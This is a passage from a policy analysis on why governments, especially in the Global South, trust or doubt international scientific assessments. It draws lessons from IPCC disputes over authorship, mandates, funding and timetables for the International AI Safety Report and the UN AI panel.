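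An official's view of the science tended to match the ministry's view of the policy, and complaints about the authors were partly objections to the policy implications of their findings. But the sceptical officials had also objected that there were too few towers and that the readings were unreliable at night. European scientists later agreed that six tonnes was unrealistically high, and by 2006 the two scientific camps mostly expected a sink of one tonne or less. An IPCC author who had dismissed the officials' doubts as politics would have missed a real weakness in the evidence.

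Lahsen's account relies on a few unnamed officials at the height of the dispute, and attitudes later changed. One official widely considered especially suspicious of campaign groups favoured more public participation after leaving government. Top officials had also opposed the Clean Development Mechanism, under which rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones, but a few prominent people from universities, state government and civil society changed their minds. Talking directly to the officials who set the policy seems to have persuaded them when having a Brazilian author on a report had not.

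Brazil also invested in its own science. For *Imagining Nations and Producing Climate-Change Knowledge in Brazil*, Bailão did fieldwork from 2012 to 2014 among the scientists who built the country's first global climate model, which ran on a supercomputer that cost about $30 million. They told Bailão they wanted to train a national community of modellers and study local concerns. They were proud of the model, but that does not show that Brazil's diplomats trusted it. The official who made the remark about the parrot might have been reassured that the model was not imported.

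CIPS's *Whose views?*, a summary of research on IPCC authors, reports that the divide between North and South is sharper than the authors' countries suggest, because many authors who represent developing countries trained in the North. A government may therefore be satisfied with the authors' nationalities but not with where they trained.

### How different countries test what experts tell them

The sociologist of science Sheila Jasanoff offers a wider explanation for these differences with the term "civic epistemology", meaning the established ways in which a society tests claims before acting on them. In the United States, parties with a stake in the outcome produce competing evidence and attack each other's in public, often in court. The British put more weight on observation, common sense and the trustworthiness of the individual expert. Germans look for a position that an inclusive group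 has worked out together. A report by a single eminent chair might therefore be more credible in Britain than in Germany.

Jean Carlos Hochsprung Miguel, Renzo Taddei and Marko Monteiro argue that Brazil and India both care about "epistemic sovereignty", meaning control over knowledge that affects their own affairs. Their chapter in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), reviews existing studies. India's concern has roots in British colonial rule, and Brazil's is tied to old fears of foreign interference in the Amazon. Both countries set up national bodies to assess climate science, India after the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers. Governments in Britain, Germany and the United States, whose scientists write more of the IPCC's reports than those of any other country, seldom worry about who wrote them.

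The chapter relies heavily on Lahsen for Brazil, so it adds less independent evidence than it might seem to. The ministries Lahsen describes also disagreed with each other, which makes it hard to speak of one Brazilian way of testing knowledge.

Elena Rowe's study of Russia, which Miguel and colleagues summarise, found that officials there, by contrast, accepted international climate science without needing Russian experts to vouch for it. The experts had little part in the key decisions. Officials used them to justify choices already made for political and economic reasons, and for guidance in international talks. Adding Russian authors to the panel's reports would probably have changed little. Before spending money on national authors, organisers of AI assessments could ask officials when they last accepted a foreign scientific finding, and who convinced them.

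### When the question itself seems unfair

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, published a count of greenhouse gas emissions by country. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, which called the exercise environmental colonialism. According to Down To Earth, they distinguished "luxury" emissions from "survival" emissions. A tonne of gas from a subsistence farmer's rice field and a tonne from a rich family's cars count the same in national totals, but Agarwal and Narain thought the difference mattered when deciding who should cut emissions.

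Better data could not settle this dispute, because both sides could agree on every tonne and still disagree. The dispute became more important in 1991, when the administration of George H. W. Bush called for cutting all greenhouse gases together. Some saw this as an attempt to claim credit for CFC cuts that the Montreal Protocol already required. Such a treaty would also have treated Indian rice fields and American cars alike. The IPCC produced neither the institute's count nor the estimate of methane from Indian rice, but both were in dispute as its first reports came out.

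The IPCC originally debated policy responses as well as science, as Pearce and Mahony explain in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Several developing countries feared that Western scientists' dominance of the panel would let the West dictate policy. India and others wanted the panel to give up its negotiating role, and in 1990 a separate committee took over drafting what became the UN climate convention. Moving the negotiations answered part of the objection, which no scientific finding could have done.

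Other complaints concerned what the IPCC's assessments counted and left out. In 1995 critics attacked the panel for valuing lives in poor countries below lives in rich ones. Kandlikar and Sagar noted that it did not mention the effects of changes in the monsoon, which brings India close to 80% of its rain. In The Intercept (2022), the energy specialist Yamina Saheb objected that the economic models behind the IPCC's projections kept the South poor, with huge areas of its land converted to absorb carbon while people in the North kept their way of life. Saheb was not speaking for a government, but her complaint is close to the one Agarwal and Narain had made three decades earlier.

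The organisers can answer some of these objections by letting sceptical governments help choose the questions. Authors can also present the same emissions data in several ways, for example as national totals, per person and by purpose, so that readers can see how the ranking changes. But if a government thinks a principle of fairness should determine the measure, scientists cannot settle that principle for it.

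### When the remedy will cost too much

The so-called Bali Box shows how quickly a country's view of emission figures can change when they imply cuts of its own. In its 2007 report the IPCC included a box giving the emission cuts that rich countries would have to make, as a group, to limit warming to 2°C. Negotiators at the climate talks in Bali used the figures, and a fairly broad range of governments and experts accepted them as a basis for sharing the effort. Bård Lahn, in another chapter of De Pryck and Hulme, writes that the scientists who had produced the figures then published an analysis that also gave cuts for developing countries. Critics attacked the numbers as unfair, and the box lost its authority.

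Kandlikar and Sagar found a similar concern in India. When Indian policymakers discussed climate change with other countries, they worried mainly that global emission cuts would slow economic growth. Developing countries also suspected that calls for green technology hid an economic agenda, because rich countries would sell the technology and were reluctant to discuss transferring it.

No assessment can remove an objection about cost. Authors can estimate what each option would cost a particular country and look for cheaper ones, but governments have to decide who pays, as they did for ozone in London in 1990. Organisers can check whether cost is the real objection by asking an official what finding, if any, would change the government's position. An official who can name one probably doubts some of the facts. Comparing ministries also helps. In Brazil, the split between the environment and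 foreign ministries revealed more about the carbon dispute than either ministry's technical arguments did.

### What governments have said about AI risk

Officials outside the frontier states have taken at least two documented positions, which the four kinds of doubt help to classify. These positions are too few to show what most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America think.

Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for open models and fair access to computing power and data. Commentators often complain that attention to distant AI risks crowds out present harms and access to the technology. The foreword reflects the concern about access, but it doesn't show that Vaishnaw shares the rest of the complaint, because a minister can want more computing power and also want to know whether models are dangerous.

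Risk assessments could address some of Vaishnaw's priorities. They could treat lack of access to AI as a risk in its own right, and study what happens to a country whose hospitals and schools cannot afford it. The UN AI panel could do this under its mandate, which covers opportunities as well as risks. The subject would fit less easily in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on risks at the frontier. Neither body could supply the computing power itself, because that is a matter of money and trade.

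The other position is that of the bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented, which asked for more say over the UN AI panel's nominations and administration. Its doubts were mainly about the panel's authors and who oversees them. This resembles India's and Brazil's concern for control over knowledge, but the panel had not yet written anything, so the bloc could not have been disputing a finding.

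Governments from both North and South also worried about who would do the work. They were wary of large technology companies because industry funds much AI research and has steered it toward commercial uses. They also distrusted parts of the UN, whose agencies compete for money and mandates. Member states were unwilling to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and sought support from a wider group of agencies.

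Neither position is a disagreement about what AI models can do. Factual objections may come once reports include more figures about particular countries, as they did when an American agency estimated India's methane emissions. The *International AI Safety Report*'s low estimate of AI use in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America may be an early target, since a national statistics office with its own survey could reasonably challenge it.

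The objections in this table are invented, but each follows a pattern from the climate disputes.

| Doubt | What an official might say about an AI report | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | "Our survey found twice as many AI users as you report." | Publish the data and method, accept the national survey as evidence, and correct the figure if it is wrong |
| The authors are not ours | "Your author from our country works for an American company." | Disclose employers and funding, and have authors meet the ministry that sets AI policy |
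| The question is framed against us | "You count misuse of AI as a risk, but not being unable to afford it." | Let governments propose questions before drafting begins, and explain what the report leaves out |
| The remedy will cost us | "Your safety tests would shut our start-ups out of the market." | Estimate the cost for small firms and compare cheaper safeguards, while leaving the question of who pays to negotiators |

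Officials may not raise their main objection first. A trade ministry that fears the cost of testing may begin by attacking the author's employer, much as Brazil's diplomats attacked their scientists' training. If the organisers replace the author and the ministry then finds fault with the survey, the organisers have probably been answering the wrong objection, though they should still check the survey.

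## Setting the mandate, the questions and the timetable

Organisers can prevent some of these objections before drafting begins. By then, others have decided who commissions and pays for the assessment, what it covers and when it appears. A ministry that had no say in those decisions can object to the assessment even if it accepts every finding.

### Who commissions the report

In the 1980s climate scientists used expert meetings, such as the one at Villach, to press governments to act. The IPCC, by contrast, had governments as its members from the start. *Governments*, Hughes's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book, reports that Haas sees this as an attempt by governments to regain control over the scientists and over diplomacy that had moved too fast. Many people inside the IPCC think officials find its reports relevant because governments belong to it. Both accounts may be right, since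 a government that fears scientists are rushing it has more reason to accept findings from a body it can slow down.

Membership of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was open, but only 30 countries sent delegates to its first session in 1988. Bert Bolin, the first chair, said that many developing countries "simply do not trust" assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had no part. The panel's leaders then set up a Trust Fund, which pays for one representative of each developing country to attend the panel's sessions and for experts to attend authors' meetings.

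The IPCC's mandate caused more trouble. The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 1988 asked the panel to assess "realistic response strategies" as well as the science (quoted in Keating 2026, *Q&A*). That wording brought the panel close to negotiating a treaty, which is why India and others wanted the treaty talks moved in 1990. The General Assembly took over the talks, which suited developing countries better because every state has one vote there and developing countries hold the majority. The IPCC kept the assessments. The UN made a similar division for AI from the outset, with a panel for evidence and a Dialogue for policy.

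Britain, which commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, also settled which governments could advise on it, because the national advisers come from the countries it invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit. The research institute IISD lists 28 of these countries for the 2026 edition, including China but not the United States, along with the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the UN. IISD reports that the advisers help shape the report's scope and review drafts, so the 2023 invitations still determine which governments can influence the questions.

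More governments could take part in creating the UN panel. An advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General in October 2023 proposed the panel a year later, and all member states could join the negotiations on resolution 79/325, which created it. Many of them had little other access to international discussions of AI governance. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on the subject.

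In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. The United States objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, so choosing different experts would not have resolved the objection. The Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could overrule a frontier state, whereas in the IPCC, which works by consensus, one determined government might have blocked the appointments. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, and its agencies have no obligation to help the panel. A ministry in Accra can infer from the American vote that Washington is less likely to control the panel, but also that the panel is more likely to lack information.

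### Who pays and who hosts the secretariat

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. Its spending exceeded its income in 2024 and 2025, and in March 2026 its secretariat projected that the money would run out by the end of 2028, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The panel must also agree on every budget by consensus. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained in December that without an agreed budget the secretariat cannot spend even the money it has. Governments had failed to agree on a budget in October, partly because some thought certain proposals favoured a particular publication date.

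Meeting online can save money, but it can also exclude the governments that most need persuading. The IPCC held its next session online, from 1 to 3 December. More than 30 African countries warned beforehand of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief for its December *Q&A* (2026) that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

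Britain alone sponsors and hosts the *International AI Safety Report*, which avoids these quarrels and lets its organisers hire an editor without the consent of 195 governments. The arrangement gives the writers technically skilled support, but it adds to doubts about the report's legitimacy and leaves it vulnerable if the British government's priorities change.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private foundation, funded the UN panel's first report. None of the three governments is a frontier state, which should ease the suspicion that the developers' home countries control the work. But no donor came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Fudan University remarks that rich countries and foundations still pay for most bodies meant to serve the Global South. Oweke writes that member states wanted UN staff to provide administrative and logistical support and to leave working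 procedures and content to the experts.

In March the Netherlands suggested that the IPCC use the UN's scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN budget roughly according to its ability to pay, as a guide for contributions. The smallest share on that scale is 0.001%, or $100 on a budget of $10 million. Payments that small would not make the panel less dependent on large donors, but they might be worth collecting, if only because they would make the governments funders of the panel as well as readers of its reports.

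### Who chooses the questions

Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report before anyone picks the authors. In early 2025 they agreed on the outlines of the current cycle's three main reports, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Countries could then begin nominating authors. Approving the outline first lets a government insist on a subject that matters to it, and makes it harder for that government to complain later that the report addressed other people's questions instead of its own.

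A government can also use the approved outline to keep a subject out. In November 2025 the IPCC co-sponsored a scientific workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system may change abruptly. When the proceedings appeared in an annex to a progress report the following March, Saudi Arabia, supported by India, demanded their deletion, arguing in part that the panel had never approved the topic. Xiaoye Zhang, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, replied that authors should include a subject when a mountain of evidence supports it. The chair moved on without the panel's usual formal acknowledgement of the report. The annex stayed, but scientists planning a workshop on a disputed subject can now expect similar objections.

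Attending a meeting does not give every country equal influence either. Hughes counted who spoke at a 2010 IPCC session in Busan, South Korea. Ten countries made 64% of the interventions, and Saudi Arabia was the only developing country among them. Hughes attributes this to experience and staff. Influential delegates come to every meeting, know the procedures and have specialists at home who have read the drafts. Developing countries more often place their IPCC contact in the weather service than in the department that handles climate policy, and many send a different person each time.

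This matters for the dispute over whether governments should have a channel to the UN AI panel. The argument about tipping points gives some support to the Northern fear of government influence. But the developing countries asked for much less power than governments have in the IPCC. Oweke describes the link they proposed as "tenuous", and Hughes's figures suggest that even a full plenary would have served Saudi Arabia better than Mali.

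Governments also left open who would write the panel's rules of procedure. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution to get a deal. If the panel's members write their own rules, they avoid deadlock, but a government can reasonably ask who checks them. Publishing the draft rules for comment, without giving any government a veto, would address much of that concern.

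The same approach could work for the questions. The ozone panels already answer questions that governments write, and the governments do not edit the answers. Each of the UN's five regional groups could submit three questions by a fixed date, so the AI panel would receive at most 15. The panel would publish the list and explain why it declined any question. If a group failed to agree on its three, the panel would proceed without them. A ministry in Ghana would still have to persuade other African governments, but it would not need the consent of the United States or China.

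### Narrow and broad mandates

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. It groups the risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. This focus leaves room to examine hard questions in depth, such as whether safety tests before release can be trusted. The report is most useful to cybersecurity agencies, regulators of advanced models and ministries that buy them.

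The UN panel's mandate includes opportunities as well as risks, so its preliminary report discussed health, schools, farming, the environment, human rights and child safety. It also found that current models and tests cover only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A health ministry whose patients speak one of the neglected languages would find this more useful than an analysis of biological weapons.

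But a broad mandate leaves few experts for each subject. The preliminary report covers eight subject areas, so an even split of the 40 members would put five on each. They first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July. They acknowledged a lack of evidence on labour markets, productivity, environmental costs, chemical and biological misuse, and whether governance tools work. Some of their conclusions are also too general to act on. According to Fudan University's summary, the report explains that medical AI must fit local clinics, referral systems and languages. A health ministry probably knows that already, and needs to know which tools have worked in clinics like its own.

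A narrow mandate is easier to fulfil, but it implies a judgement about what matters. If a report covers loss of control but not access to AI, a reader in a country with few AI users may infer that governments should worry about loss of control first. The writers can reduce this impression by stating that their choice of subjects is not a ranking, and by naming the reports that cover the subjects they left out.

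Since Bengio leads both assessments, the two could also divide the work. The UN panel could take the *International AI Safety Report*'s chapters on frontier risks as a starting point and spend most of its own time on health, work and language. This would carry the influence of the Bletchley guest list into a UN document, so panel members from countries that were not invited should check those chapters.

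### The deadlock over the climate panel's timetable

Governments still have not agreed when the three main reports of the IPCC's current cycle should appear. The dispute concerns the "global stocktake", a review, held every five years, of progress under the Paris climate agreement. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained after the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa.

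| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. They argue that the stocktake will guide the next national climate targets and should use the latest science. The Cook Islands, supported by a dozen other states, said in March that the co-chairs' schedule already gave governments enough time for review. According to Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours the faster schedule, these governments think dedicated efforts to include developing countries work better than delay.

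India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want a longer timetable. They say that small ministries cannot review several long drafts at once and that a rushed schedule would leave out scientists from developing countries. Third World Network, a group of non-governmental organisations sympathetic to this side, reports that India asked for eight weeks for each review, no reviews during UN climate negotiations and no back-to-back approval sessions. India also argues that the IPCC exists to inform the world about climate change and should not arrange its work around one diplomatic process. It adds that aligning with the 2028 stocktake would not solve the problem for long, because no report from the following cycle could be ready for the 2033 stocktake.

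Both sides therefore claim to defend the countries with the least capacity, and those countries are divided. Chad valued the stocktake but also asked the panel to consider how much poor countries could review. Tanzania and Zimbabwe stressed the need for time, while Nepal said that delay made things harder for small delegations. The argument about capacity is sound, as the case of India's single overworked official in the 1990s showed. But Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas, so they have an obvious interest in keeping a report on cutting emissions out of the 2028 talks. Offering money and staff for national reviews would help to distinguish a lack of capacity from a wish for delay, because a government that lacked only capacity should then be willing to move faster.

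The longest and shortest options finish only ten months apart. Even the shortest would deliver only the first report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three reports by April 2028, but that proposal was dropped.

Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October session was the sixth in a row to end without a decision. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026. On 4 December governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea's estimate is right, the reports will not be ready by the end of 2028, and the governments that wanted a slower timetable will largely have got their way without persuading the others.

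The ozone treaty avoided this kind of fight because its text requires a review at least every four years. The IPCC has no fixed interval, so governments can bargain over the timing of each cycle. India now wants the rules to set cycles of seven years. The UN AI panel's mandate requires a report every year, so a government that wanted to delay one would have to reopen the mandate, which is much harder than withholding consent at a meeting.

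### What a yearly report leaves out

The IPCC's current schedule shows why an assessment takes six or seven years. The cycle opened in July 2023, governments took until early 2025 to agree on the outlines, and the IPCC selected the authors that August. Experts will comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the last. The first main report is not due before April 2028, and an AI report on that schedule would describe models its readers no longer used.

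A yearly report has to drop or shorten some of these steps. If the UN AI panel gave governments three reviews of eight weeks each, the length India wants from the IPCC, the reviews would take 24 weeks, nearly half the year, not counting time for revisions. The panel wrote its first report in about four months and has ten months before its next report goes to the Dialogue in May 2027. It could probably manage one proper review and a short round of questions, but not the IPCC's whole sequence.

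The pace of reporting also affects which evidence is included. A developer can test a new model and publish the results within weeks, whereas a study of how AI changes employment in Nigerian banks may take three years. A report written from scratch every spring will tend to rely on evidence that can be produced quickly, most of which comes from the frontier states. The gaps that the UN panel's members listed fit this pattern, since several concern slow effects on work, the environment and society. If reports are frequent, a ministry with one AI specialist may also spend a good part of each year reading drafts and summaries.

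The IPCC considered a related problem in 2017, because its assessment cycle did not match the five-year stocktakes. Bomzan describes the three options it discussed: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway through, or its usual seven-year cycle with special reports timed for the stocktakes. The group that studied the options could not agree on one.

AI assessments could still borrow the idea of working on two timetables. The yearly report would cover what changes quickly, such as model capabilities, security incidents and safeguards. The UN panel could also publish one longer study a year, each prepared over about three years, the length of an IPBES cycle. The first might cover work, the second health and the third language. Three years would leave time to take questions from governments, gather new data from countries that have little, and hold more than one round of comments.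 The panel's thematic briefs do not fill this role, because they are meant to appear faster than the yearly report.

The drawback is that the panel would always have several studies under way, which 40 part-time members could not write alone. It would need more authors, and where it looked for them would depend on the subjects chosen. A study of AI in banking, clinics or local languages could draw on experts in Nairobi, Dhaka or Lima who would have little to add to a chapter on frontier models.

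## Choosing authors from more countries

Experts in Nairobi, Dhaka or Lima can join an assessment only if somebody nominates them. In the IPCC, governments mostly do this. The secretariat writes to each country's focal point, usually an official in an environment ministry or weather service, and to approved outside organisations. The focal points and organisations have about three months to propose nominees. The bureau of each working group, the scientists whom governments elected to lead it, then chooses the authors with help from a small technical support unit.

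Hughes (2024), in *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, describes how the IPCC chooses its authors. Staff compare publication records and citation counts, then check the teams against the panel's criteria, which cover the range of views, geography, gender and previous IPCC experience. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The full bureau can send a list back, as it did with the physical science group's list for the Fifth Assessment. For the Sixth, the panel received 2,858 nominations from 105 countries and selected 721 people, about one in four.

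Governments filter the names before the IPCC selects its authors, and some are much more active than others. Britain forwarded all 154 of its applicants for the Fifth Assessment. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) reports that one African author never heard back from the national focal point and had to apply through an international organisation. In an IPCC survey, half of the focal points that replied from developing countries and economies in transition had nominated nobody for the Fourth Assessment, while more than 90% of those from developed countries had nominated someone. Only 38 of 194 governments answered, and they were probably the more engaged ones. A ministry concerned about having no authors should first check whether it nominated any.

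The mix of authors has still changed a great deal since 1990, when 11% worked in the global South and only about 20 countries had any. By the Sixth Assessment, according to Tandon, the South's share was 38% and 87 countries had authors. The American share fell from almost 30% to around 10%. The records for the earliest reports are incomplete, but the trend is too large to be explained by the gaps.

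The poorest countries gained less. Standring's *Participant Diversity*, a chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book, reports that low-income and lower-middle-income countries supplied only 14% of authors in the Sixth Assessment, although that group includes India. The chapter attributes the South's gains partly to lobbying by Brazil, China and India and partly to the growth of their scientific institutions.

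### Three counts of the same authors

The three main reports of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment have 664 authors, a group that *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (IPCC, 2026) describes as geographically balanced. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025), a Carbon Brief analysis, gives two other figures.

| Count | Whom it includes | Share | Approximate number |
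|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors from developing countries or economies in transition | 51.4% | 341 |
| Tandon, by citizenship | Citizens of countries in the global South | 50% | 332 |
| Tandon, by workplace | Authors at institutions in the global South | 42% | 280 |

The two Carbon Brief figures differ because many scientists move abroad to work. For example, Yamina Saheb, the energy specialist who criticised the IPCC's economic models, has French and Algerian citizenship and works in Paris. When she applied to join the Sixth Assessment, the French focal point warned her of extremely tough competition among French applicants, so Algeria nominated her with French support. The IPCC's records list her as an Algerian citizen working in France, so she counts as Southern by citizenship and Northern by country of work.

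The IPCC's figure and Carbon Brief's citizenship figure differ by only about nine people, probably because the two organizations group countries differently. Carbon Brief puts all of Europe in the North, while the IPCC counts economies in transition (formerly communist countries) together with developing ones.

The IPCC does not say whether it counted citizenship or workplace, but the African figures suggest citizenship. It lists 15.7% of the authors, or about 104 people, as coming from Africa, while Carbon Brief found around 70 authors at African institutions. If the IPCC counted citizenship, roughly a third of the African authors work on other continents.

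A ministry that doubts an assessment should look first at where its authors work. An author employed in the country can come to a meeting, knows which local data exist and will probably still be there when the report comes out. The IPCC's draft recommendations from a 2025 expert meeting on diversity similarly describe authors who live in poorer countries as the panel's "ambassadors" there. They recommend that the bureau consider whether selecting authors by residence would serve the panel's aims better than selecting them by citizenship.

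Counting authors by workplace can also mislead. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. The Brazilian officials who distrusted their country's climate scientists objected to the scientists' training and funding, which counts by workplace or citizenship don't include.

The 664 authors come from 90 countries, so about 105 of the IPCC's 195 member governments, more than half, have no author. Five countries (Britain, the United States, Australia, Germany and China) supply 209 authors, nearly a third. Authors are also concentrated within regions, which the regional shares don't show. The University of Cape Town has ten authors, about one in seven of those who work in Africa.

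A small part of the recent rise in the South's share also comes from a drop in American authors. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment, and the number of American authors fell to 55, from 74 in the Sixth. With 19 more Americans, the South's share by workplace would be 41% instead of 42%.

### Who drafts the summary

Few ministers read the chapters of an IPCC report, but many read its summary for policymakers. Far fewer people write the summary than the chapters. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) counted the summaries' drafting authors by country for the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of them. The United States supplied 14%, and Germany and Britain 10% each.

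The working group's co-chairs assemble the drafting team, usually with two people from each chapter. They look for authors who can summarise clearly and speak English confidently, because drafters have to defend the text in front of governments. Drafters also have to volunteer for work on top of their chapters. These requirements are sensible, but they favour people who have research assistants and speak English natively. All of the 14 countries except the Netherlands also had a scientist on the bureau, as a co-chair or in another post, so a government that wants drafters should probably seek a seat there as well as nominating authors.

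Similar inequalities exist inside the chapters. Two coordinating lead authors run each chapter, normally one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. Hughes reports that everyone interviewed on the subject indicated that the author from the developed country was really in charge. Many of those interviews date from 2010 and 2011, when the South had far fewer authors, so the pattern may have weakened since.

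Chapter teams also invite contributing authors, usually colleagues of people already on the team, who send in text, graphs or data without attending the meetings. In 2011, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar studied who wrote the first four IPCC assessments. Hughes reports their finding that 90% of contributing authors came from the developed countries and economies in transition listed in Annex I of the climate convention. They also found that Australia and New Zealand had five times the global average number of authors. Hughes links this to steady government investment in the IPCC, including organised national procedures for finding nominees.

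The IPCC's technical support units have more influence than their name suggests, because their five to fifteen staff help select the authors, run the timetable and edit the chapters. *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* (Hughes, 2024) describes the units as the only part of the organisation that works on the reports full time. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for each unit and usually houses it at that co-chair's institution, and the staff concentrate on supporting that co-chair. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a paper on designing a panel for drug-resistant infections, notes a more concerted recent effort to get developing-country governments to support their own co-chairs.

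Counting countries can also hide where authors trained. According to Standring, a 2016 study by Corbera and colleagues found that many of the panel's authors on limiting climate change who were ostensibly from the South had come through Northern academic and professional networks, and that national targets encouraged "gaming the system". But working in the North does not guarantee Northern opinions. Saheb's application through Algeria was within the rules, and she became one of the panel's sharper critics.

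### What keeps authors from contributing

The IPCC does not pay its authors, though its Trust Fund covers travel for those from developing countries. Lead authors give several months' work over an assessment cycle, often on top of a full-time job. In a 2019 IPCC survey answered by 533 of 1,520 contributors, 55% named lack of time as a barrier, 31% had trouble getting computers or research materials, and 31% lacked financial support at home.

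Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the working group on impacts in the Sixth Assessment, told Tandon that participation dropped off among the authors with the fewest resources as the cycle grew longer. A European university may free a professor from teaching to work on an IPCC chapter, but a city government or consultancy in Africa will often see that work as a distraction from paid work. Some of these authors are listed in the first year but have little influence by the third, when the drafting decisions matter most.

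All the meetings are in English. Only 65% of the survey's respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully, and 76% agreed that colleagues respected those who spoke or wrote English poorly. Discussion habits matter too. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a French co-chair in the Sixth Assessment, noticed that Europeans and Americans would interrupt a chapter leader, while authors from some Asian countries waited to be invited to speak. She hired trainers for the whole group and thought they helped. An African woman in another survey was confident and had good English but still reported that "I was never listened to", so language training would not have solved her problem.

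Access to journals is a more practical obstacle. Assessments review published research, and many African universities cannot afford journal subscriptions. During the Fourth Assessment, the physical science unit persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access. The unit working on limiting climate change could not get the same access for the Fifth, so some authors asked colleagues to email them articles. A UN library service was supposed to fix this for the Sixth, but Saheb found it very complicated to use. She also complained that authors rarely cite research in languages other than English, even though the rules allow it.

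Visas are not among the six most common barriers in the survey, but they may matter more to an annual AI report, because an author who waits three months for a visa could miss one of only a few drafting meetings. Holding some meetings in countries that are easy to enter would help, but moving them all online would not, because poor connections cut some authors off completely when the IPCC did that during the pandemic.

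### Counting the AI bodies

Resolution 79/325, which created the UN AI panel, allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This keeps the frontier states from filling the panel with their own citizens. But a nationality rule would count a Kenyan researcher at a Californian university as Kenyan. The IPCC seems to count people the same way. A ministry that wants to judge the panel should therefore take the names the General Assembly approved and list each member's citizenship, workplace and main employer separately.

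The panel has 40 members, so at least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no author of their own on it. The *International AI Safety Report* has the same problem, with a writing team of little more than 30. Most governments will have to decide whether to trust other countries' experts, so it matters more to them that their region has members who will answer their questions.

The four members employed by American technology firms, who make up 10% of the panel, should be counted separately. Since no more than two members can share an affiliation, they must work for at least two companies. Counting only main jobs misses consulting fees, research grants and shares, and some academics depend on AI companies for money or computing power. A ministry would learn more from a public declaration of all these interests than from the 10% figure.

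The four can explain how developers test models, but they should not draft the judgment on whether those tests are good enough. The panel could have members without company ties write the conclusions about company safeguards, and publish which members drafted each section.

A ministry judging how international the *International AI Safety Report* is should count its writers and national advisers separately. The advisers' role is closer to that of IPCC reviewers than lead authors, so counting them as authors would make the report look more international than its drafting is. Even among the advisers' 28 countries, only three (11%) are African, while African states make up 28% of UN members. The IPCC's experience with its support units suggests that the secretariat's location in Britain can also affect whose concerns get the most attention.

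### Quotas, paired chairs, paid time and drafting roles

The IPCC has no quotas for nationality or gender. Ko Barrett, then one of its vice-chairs, told Tandon that the bureau's first duty was to find the expertise the outline called for. The 2025 draft recommendations suggest that the bureau could consider minimum numbers for under-represented subregions, though the participants did not agree on everything in the document.

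Selection criteria seem to change who is chosen. Women made up 8% of authors in the IPCC's First Assessment and 46% in the Seventh, and Hughes credits part of the earlier increase to greater awareness and formal criteria. But society changed over the same period, and nobody compared the IPCC with a similar body that had no such criteria. A regional minimum also works only if governments nominate people. For the AI bodies, a regional minimum based on where authors work would be harder to game than one based on citizenship, and universities in the region could propose names when a ministry does not.

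The IPCC has long used paired chairs, and its record suggests that the title means little without staff. The UN AI panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio and Ressa meet that requirement, but Bengio also chairs an established assessment with a British secretariat. Giving Ressa her own research staff, preferably in Manila or another city in the Global South, would test whether the pairing can work when both co-chairs have support.

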